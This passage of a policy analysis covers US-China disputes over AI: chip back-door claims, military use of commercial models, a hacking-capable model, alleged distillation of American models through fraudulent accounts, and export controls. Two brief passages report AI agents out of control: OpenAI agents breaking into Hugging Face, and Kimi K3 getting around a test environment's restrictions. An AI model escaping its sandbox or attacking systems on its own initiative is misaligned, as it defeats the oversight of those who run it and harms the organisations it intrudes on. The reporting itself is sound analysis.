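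Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying that the H20 had a back door, but also in not building one, since its discovery could ruin the company's business abroad. Chinese companies already owned H20s, which Chinese laboratories could examine. The regulator does not appear to have published a finding of a back door. The absence of a finding doesn't settle the matter, because hidden functions are hard to rule out in a complicated chip, but it leaves the accusation without public evidence.

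China's concern about future chips is more reasonable. If Congress requires American chips to report their location, a Chinese buyer has good reason to ask what else they might report, and to whom. A Chinese regulator could sincerely worry about this and also welcome a reason for Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

The dispute ended without a public verdict, but Nvidia's position in China collapsed anyway. In December 2025 Washington cleared exports of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Beijing then told customs agents not to admit the chips and told Chinese firms to pause their orders, according to *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus. By then, according to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the company's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators had fallen from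 95 per cent to zero. The summons can't explain all of that decline, because American bans had kept many of Nvidia's chips out of China for years and Beijing also put pressure on the company on other grounds, including competition law.

### Commercial models in American military operations

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. Jiang criticised using AI "as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations", letting it have too much influence over decisions about war, and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He warned that the future in the film The Terminator could come true. The facts in the exchange came from the reporter's question, and Jiang had not announced any Chinese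 investigation.

The evidence that the American military used AI against Iran is fairly strong. Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in its attack, even though Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The military, including Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has since confirmed that it used various AI tools in the war, according to the Indonesian news site VOI. Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*, an AFP report in Dawn.

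The public evidence establishes that American forces used commercial AI in the operation, but not that they let a model decide whom to kill. It is not publicly known how far Claude's output shaped any particular strike. This matters in judging Jiang's claim about algorithms with the power of life and death, because letting a model pick targets is much more alarming than asking it to summarise intelligence reports, though both are uses of AI in war.

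Still, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives the charge some support. The Pentagon blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal warfare, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). The Pentagon also cleared Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, for use in a classified setting. Anthropic had rejected a clause that would have allowed the government any lawful use of its models, with no say for the company. Jiang's word "unrestricted" is a little too strong, because the law would still have applied. A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in late August.

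Whether Jiang's complaint about sovereignty is justified depends mostly on one's view of the attacks themselves, because a bombing raid that breaks international law would break it without AI too.

China's own commitments on military AI are loosely worded. The defence ministry published Jiang's answer in Chinese and English, and both versions state that humans should remain in charge of military AI. Only the English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The state news agency's English report, carried by China Daily (2026), put this firmer promise in its opening sentence. The difference may be no more than a generous translation. The Chinese military's procurement records suggest that it also wants AI for intelligence analysis and planning, but Jiang did not say which of those uses Beijing would rule out.

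### American models that can hack

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 4 May, Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, complained at a United Nations conference in Geneva that an American company had released a model with "exceptional cyber capabilities". He did not name Anthropic or Mythos. The speech, published as *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (2026), is the most developed official Chinese argument on the subject.

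Wang expected other countries to have similar models before long, and was more concerned about how the United States was managing the risks of this one. Only a small group of companies and institutions had been able to test their defences with it. Wang thought this meant a company's rules were replacing national rules and a small circle global governance, which would put the networks of every country outside the circle in greater danger.

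This criticism has some merit, because a private American company was deciding who could find their own weaknesses early, and Chinese banks and power companies had no way to apply. But Wang did not explain how wider access would have been safer. If Anthropic had offered Mythos to everyone, criminals would have had it too. When a selected company uses the model to repair widely used software, Chinese users of that software also benefit.

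American agencies' interest in Mythos gives Beijing a better argument. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in the spring the NSA was among the few agencies with access to an early version, while CISA, whose job is defence, had none. The NSA also has defensive duties, so its access alone is weak evidence of offensive use. By early June, however, TechCrunch was reporting that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary remarks that Beijing reads such reports too.

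Chinese officials seem to be worried in private as well. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resent being denied even ordinary use of it, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They have reason to see Anthropic as unfriendly, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

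Other Chinese warnings are less official. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. Zhou's company would probably benefit from a Chinese effort to build a rival. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, was milder, worrying in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough would concentrate power in a few technology giants and sharpen competition between countries.

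State security minister Chen Yixin's September article was the most senior intervention, and it began with political security rather than foreign hacking. Chen said "hostile forces" were using generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply, in the translation quoted by Martin. Chen also complained about foreign export controls and closed models. The proposed remedy was largely domestic, a comprehensive Chinese system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

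Western governments largely agree with Chen about the technical danger. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, though Martin notes that cyberattacks have not risen in proportion. Chen did not mention China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

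The day after Chen's article appeared, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American AI companies' claims that China's AI development threatens the United States. Guo replied that spreading AI threat narratives served nobody's interests. Chen had presented two American models as a serious threat to China. Both statements are defensible, since some threats are real and others exaggerated, but Guo did not explain how to tell them apart.

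### American agents out of control

Chinese state media also covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), an article in Japanese, compared the intrusion to the plot of The Terminator. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the Global Times, focused more on the Chinese model that had helped Hugging Face investigate, and quoted Chinese experts who saw the episode as an argument for openness and against technology barriers.

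Only state media appear to have commented directly on the intrusion, and no Chinese ministry seems to have accused Washington or OpenAI of misuse over it. "Misuse" would have been a poor description, because nobody had ordered the agents to attack. An escape like this is evidence of poor control by a developer rather than hostile intent by a government.

Chinese officials do discuss the risk of losing control of AI in general terms. The Cyberspace Administration's safety framework of September 2024 already raised the possibility that a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". An accusation aimed only at American developers would also have been hard to sustain for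 long, because in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

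## Is training on a rival's model outputs theft or ordinary practice?

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is ordinary practice when the stronger model's owner permits it, and American companies do it routinely. The American complaint is that Chinese companies trained on Claude, GPT and other models without permission, often through accounts opened under false pretences. At least some of them probably did. Such training looks like a breach of contract, but it is much less clear whether it is legally theft, and no court appears to have decided the question.

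### How distillation works

Distillation uses two models, called the teacher and the student. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In their method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities:

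pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the teacher is continuing "The capital of France is" and scores "Paris" 6, "Lyon" 3 and "banana" 0. If these were the only options, their probabilities would be about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent at T = 1, and about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at T = 3. The student learns more from these softened probabilities than from the right answer alone, because they show that Lyon is a much better wrong answer than banana.

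Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. In the classic version, the loss is

L = α T² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − (1 − α) log q̂(y)

where p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student. The sum measures how far apart they are, and is zero when they match exactly. The second part is the ordinary training loss, in which q̂(y) is the student's unsoftened probability for the correct token y. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between the two parts. Softening makes the first part's influence on training shrink by roughly T², so the formula multiplies it by T² to compensate.

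A developer needs the teacher's full probabilities to use this loss, which is easy with its own model or an open-weight one. A customer who pays to use a closed model through an API usually gets only text. The customer can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them, one token at a time:

L = −Σₖ log q(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the question and yₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. Developers use the same next-token loss to train on books or web pages. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for the practice than distillation.

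If the teacher answers the same question many times at T = 1, the student's average loss on those answers equals the gap between the two models' probabilities plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. With enough samples, the student therefore learns the same thing as it would from the full probabilities, but more slowly. In the example, a hundred samples would contain about 95 answers of "Paris" and five of "Lyon", a split that the full probabilities give at once.

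Developers also use strong models to write exercises for a student model or to grade its answers. American officials tend to count these uses as distillation, although neither formula describes them.

*Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes distillation from a larger model as a common way to train small ones, and cites examples from Google and Meta. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral also distils its own larger models.

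### The first accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent complaint in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors in American AI. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek later told the referees of its R1 paper, which Nature published that September, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text generated by those models.

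In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that most of the hostile activity OpenAI had seen came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

The most detailed public account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

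According to Anthropic, MiniMax mainly wanted help with coding and using software tools, while Moonshot was also interested in data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and asked it for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the inoffensive answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

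Anthropic gave better grounds for its attributions here than it had for GTG-1002, the alleged Chinese hacking group. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders still can't check the account records behind these claims, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for stricter limits on chip exports, which would handicap these competitors. But an ordinary customer would have little reason to behave as Anthropic says these three did, and its claims are specific enough for the companies to contest in detail.

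Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, including one that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

### The White House memo

The White House science office made the accusation official policy on 23 April 2026 in a memo known as NSTM-4. According to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), Kratsios promised that the government would work with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns. The government would also share information with them, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

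The memo stated policy but was not binding and carried no sanctions, The Next Web notes. Lawfare called it "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese laboratories. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the campaigns, but his most specific public claims closely resembled what Anthropic had reported two months earlier. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic had named the same three companies.

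In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. A presidential memorandum instructed government agencies to work with private companies against malicious distillation.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a week, Kratsios had accused the company of using large-scale distillation to target Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Other officials talked of investigations and sanctions.

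In an X post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios wrote that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" meant to steal American technology was unacceptable. He had a practical reason to distinguish the two, since many American businesses use open-weight models and developers of small models often rely on distillation.

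MOFCOM replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its spokesperson said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal backing, and called them a double standard. The spokesperson also said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited American firms that opposed sanctions.

MOFCOM's spokesperson complained that Washington had ignored how little time separated the release of Chinese models from that of the American models they had supposedly copied. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that Kimi K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, takes months, and Moonshot could hardly have based it on a model that had only just come out. But a developer can add new training examples in the last weeks before release, and the later American charge was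 that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs in those late stages. If Anthropic is right about how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model, a short gap between releases would not prevent this.

In private, the two governments sounded more moderate and closer together than they did in public. American Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that same month and warned that some of the activity *could* amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting if it did amount to theft. They made no concrete commitments. This account comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that relied here on anonymous sources, including an American official.

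### The September advisory

The security agencies' joint advisory of 8 September is Washington's fullest version of the charge. The agencies alleged that the six companies they named had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Their allegations against each company, as CyberScoop and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarise them, were these:

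| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT; Grok 4 | Reasoning, agents, legal and other specialist writing |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics and computer vision in Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents in its Qwen models |
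| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agents in its Step 4 model |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

This is much more specific than the April memo, though some details should be read with care. According to SecureWorld, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek used. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those three American models was released, so their outputs could only have gone into later versions. Of the listed models, only the older GPT-4 variants could have helped train the originals.

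The agencies also called the widely quoted $5.6 million training cost for DeepSeek's V3 "misleading" because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies did not estimate the true cost.

Their case was weakest on the role of the Chinese state. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but offered no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns, as SecureWorld points out. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but no instructions to distil American models.

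The next day China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) answered that the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". Most of the statement defended distillation as a neutral method that developers use worldwide. The ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security, and of endorsing the "unfair terms" in those companies' user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions.

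### How much could a rival learn from 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges. If each came to 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion that a large model might train on. Split by company, the same assumption gives about 26 billion tokens for MiniMax, 6.8 billion for Moonshot and 0.3 billion for DeepSeek, whose share is 0.002 per cent of 15 trillion. The real figures could be several times higher, because a coding session can run well past 2,000 tokens, but they would still be small compared with the whole training set.

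The comparison can mislead, though, because developers use data differently at each stage of training. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text of mixed quality (pretraining), then from a smaller and better selection (mid-training), and finally learns to follow instructions and work through problems (post-training). *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) notes that mid-training uses orders of magnitude more tokens than post-training, and pretraining uses even more. A few billion tokens would make little difference to pretraining but could be more than enough for post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, generated with R1, to turn small models from Alibaba and Meta into capable reasoners. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges with Claude are more than four times as many.

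*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests how much a small model can gain from training on a larger one's worked solutions. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, initially solved 0.76 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved 3.43 per cent after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on solutions written by Gemini, Claude or GPT. Nearly all the improvement came from training on the steps, which helps to explain why Chinese developers would want American models' reasoning as well as their answers.

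The same paper shows the method's limits. On MATH, a harder set of problems, bare answers raised the score from 1 to 11 per cent, and worked solutions raised it only slightly more, to between 12 and 16 per cent. The student model also had only 3 billion parameters, so it had much to gain from a frontier model. Kimi K3 was already close to the frontier and would presumably have gained less.

Mistral's researchers got better pretraining results from a medium-sized teacher model than from a much stronger one, but the stronger teacher was better in post-training. If this holds generally, a company with a decent model of its own would have the most reason to want Claude's outputs near the end of training, when it needs the fewest of them.

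Some developers think that even this overstates the importance of distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly "cold-start" material, which prepares a model for reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever worked. The author believes the real gains in ability come from this stage, and that Chinese companies distil largely because it is cheaper and less trouble than paying experts to write examples. This is a good argument against treating Chinese models as just copies. But Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would directly help the stage the author considers most important.

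Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This suggests that American outputs mattered a good deal to at least one company. Yet on 23 November Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design.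 Distillation probably saved the leading Chinese companies time and money, perhaps a lot of both, but it can't account for everything they have built.

### Breach of contract, copyright and trade secrets

Contract law gives the American companies their best case. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Google says that distilling Gemini without permission breaks its terms. Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competing systems without its permission, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese developer that opened Claude accounts under false details and trained a rival model on the answers would have broken several of Anthropic's rules.

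In complaining about unfair terms, MOFCOM is objecting to the rules more than claiming that Chinese companies followed them. It has a point about competition, because a ban on training rival models protects the company that wrote it, whatever it does for national security. But the ban isn't aimed only at China. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, complains that it also stops Western developers from learning from GPT or Claude.

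Breaking a contract is not usually theft. American companies have so far preferred lobbying to suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that this was because neither country's law clearly defines distillation, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a company can sue for breach of contract without such a definition. A company that sued might have trouble collecting damages from a defendant in China, and it would have to show its evidence in court.

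Copyright is a weak basis for the charge of theft. The US Copyright Office holds that text written entirely by a machine has no human author and therefore no copyright, and a federal appeals court took the same view of a machine-made picture in 2025. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer any rights it has in the output. Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated work, but in a 2023 case the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright to the man who wrote the prompts, and by that logic the distiller would own the answers.

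A trade secret claim might be stronger for some of the material. American law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids acquiring it by improper means, including misrepresentation. It also permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. An answer that Anthropic sells to any paying customer is hardly a secret. The reasoning a model produces before it answers is a better candidate, because developers hide it. Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct this reasoning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) also raises the possibility that a teacher may repeat parts of its proprietary training data that it has memorised, and that a student trained on its answers may learn them too. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened between Claude and a Chinese model.

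Google calls unauthorised distillation "a form of" intellectual property theft. That may be fair as a moral judgement, but it is imprecise as a description, because the Chinese companies took an enormous number of the models' answers rather than the models themselves.

### Does distillation strip out safeguards?

Anthropic argues on security grounds that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The new model learns from the original's outputs, so if those are all about coding, it may gain the original's coding skill without learning to refuse requests for help with weapons. Anthropic adds that the danger grows if the developer then publishes the new model's weights.

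This is plausible, but a distilled model's safeguards depend mainly on how its developer trains it, and less on permission than Anthropic implies. A company that distilled Claude under licence, using the same coding examples, would end up with a model that lacked the same safeguards. Either company could then teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, or include Claude's refusals in the training data. DeepSeek's alleged requests for politically safe answers suggest that Chinese developers know how to teach a model what to avoid. CAISI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fit this view, since the model refused most openly malicious requests despite its weaknesses elsewhere.

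### "No evidence" and "everyone does it"

MOFCOM's spokesperson gave its two main replies in July, saying that there was no evidence that Chinese companies had relied on distillation and that distillation was common in the industry. MOFCOM can deny that Chinese companies did this and also defend the practice as normal without contradicting itself. But the second claim makes the first less convincing, because if distillation is common, Chinese developers presumably use it too.

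Much of the evidence against the first claim comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they had trained models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These papers make it hard to maintain that the charge has no factual basis, but they don't prove the American figures or that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

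MOFCOM's second claim is true but does not quite address Washington's charge. Anthropic, Kratsios and the three security agencies all acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to doing it covertly, on a huge scale and against the provider's terms. MOFCOM defended the technique but said almost nothing about the accounts used for it.

American companies have encouraged this confusion by calling the practice a "distillation attack". In an essay summarised in *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert argues that the phrase lumps a standard technique together with specific abuses, such as using false identities and breaking terms of service. He worries that Congress will hurt American companies that build on Chinese models. Some large American firms share this concern. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face,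 asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction. Less than three weeks later Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training.

MOFCOM could have made more of another double standard. American developers built their models partly from books, articles and pictures used without the owners' consent, and CyberScoop notes that they are now defending lawsuits over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that has argued in court that training on other people's writing is fair use is in an awkward position when it calls training on its own model's writing theft. The moral difference between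 the two is smaller than the legal one, which arises because Anthropic's customers accept its terms, while most of those authors had no contract with the AI companies.

### Do American companies distil Chinese models?

Some American companies train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. MOFCOM's September statement says that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, though it names none of them. One example is Nvidia's 2025 technical report on its Llama-Nemotron models, which the company trained partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. Sequoia gives a more recent example, Inkling, a Western model whose developer had what Sequoia calls "a legal path to learn from a Chinese open model", Kimi. It is harder to establish from a few examples whether "many" American companies do this, as MOFCOM said in July.

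These companies had permission, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows developers to train other models on its outputs. Nvidia could therefore do so openly, and it credited DeepSeek in its report.

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model it had made by further training the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. People often cite this as another example of Americans distilling Chinese AI, but distillation means training on a model's outputs, and Cursor started from the model itself. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its announcement and admitted the connection only after users had spotted it. Moonshot nevertheless congratulated Cursor and said it had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership.

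Cursor probably got more from Moonshot than any distiller could get from Claude, since it received every parameter of a finished model. Nobody calls this theft, because Moonshot agreed to it. MOFCOM is right that knowledge passes between the two countries' models in both directions, but wrong to treat that as proof of a double standard. Chinese developers have chosen to give away what the leading American developers sell with conditions. Someone can consider the Chinese choice more generous and still expect the American developers' customers to follow those conditions.

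### Sanctions and quieter defences

Washington has threatened to punish distillation but has done little so far. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026, would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. There was also talk of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any of them over distillation by mid-October.

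American developers' own defences seem to have had more effect, if the account of Z.ai's delay is right. In October, Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The security agencies have also recommended that companies give suspected distillers worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, without telling them. A warning would help a real distiller get around the measure. But a company that tests models or uses them heavily can look much like a distiller, so an honest customer could be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

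## Are American controls on AI a security measure or protectionism?

American chip controls are mainly an attempt to hold back a strategic rival. Protectionism normally helps domestic companies, but the controls have helped to destroy the Chinese business of Nvidia, the leading American seller. Washington has weakened its security argument, however, by licensing some of the chips in return for a share of the revenue. It has also talked about a general ban on Chinese AI models but has not imposed one. Such a ban would look far more protectionist than the chip controls, because it would send customers to American developers and do little to stop hackers.

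### A test for any country's controls

Officials rarely admit to protectionism, and a government can have security and commercial motives at the same time. It is easier to judge what a measure does, by asking four questions:

1. Does it shield domestic sellers from competition, or cost them sales?
2. Does it fit the threat that the government gives as its reason?
3. Does it apply to everyone who poses that threat, including domestic firms?
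4. Does the government trade it away in commercial bargaining?

The answers can conflict. For example, a chip ban hurts American chipmakers but helps American AI developers, because their Chinese rivals get less computing power. Bargaining over a control is not always a sign of protectionism either, since governments also negotiate over missiles. Trading a control for a matching security concession suggests little about the original motive, but officials who give one up for money probably did not think the danger was very serious.

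### The World Trade Organization's security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have agreed not to ban or restrict most exports to each other, and to treat all members' trade alike. Article XXI of their main treaty on goods makes an exception for actions that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The actions must concern nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or "other emergency in international relations". Military supplies include ordinary goods that go "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment.

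The United States has long argued that the word "considers" leaves the decision to each government, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's security defence of its limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, but only after checking for itself that an emergency existed. On 9 December 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Three days later China filed a complaint at the WTO against the American chip rules. Washington agreed to consultations but said the WTO could not review questions of national security. China does not appear to have asked for a panel since. Winning would bring it little, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. It has had too few judges since December 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments.

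A panel might well find the case difficult. The clause on military supplies would probably suit the United States better than the one on emergencies, because China's armed forces want AI and use the same kinds of chips as everyone else. But American lawyers would then have to explain how a chip that Alibaba uses to recommend products to shoppers indirectly supplies the army. Even an American victory would establish only that the exception covers the rules, since a government can meet the conditions of Article XXI and still welcome the benefit to its own companies.

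### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that caught chips redesigned for China, and licences for dozens of other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
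| January 2025 | New checks by chip factories on their customers, and a worldwide licensing system (the AI Diffusion Rule) that never came into force |
| April 2025 | Stop to sales of Nvidia's H20 in China, reversed in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

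The US government has given a fairly consistent military reason for its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, said the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Kelley Drye summarises the aim of the December 2024 rules in similar terms, mentioning advanced weapon systems as well as AI.

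The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2022 rule restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In 2023 the government stopped using connection speed as a condition, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. Nvidia would not keep redesigning its chips to get around these rules if the rules protected it.

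Controls on chipmaking equipment left larger gaps. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from foreign suppliers, including the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, according to a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee complains that many important tools can still go to most Chinese factories. These gaps fit poorly with the stated threat, but they mostly help American toolmakers sell to China.

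Alongside these countrywide rules, Washington uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular organisations. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote if they have reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Removing it takes a unanimous vote. A listing can cover every item subject to American export law, including ordinary products that other organisations in the same country can buy freely. The government usually publishes only a sentence or two of explanation, so outsiders have trouble checking its reasons.

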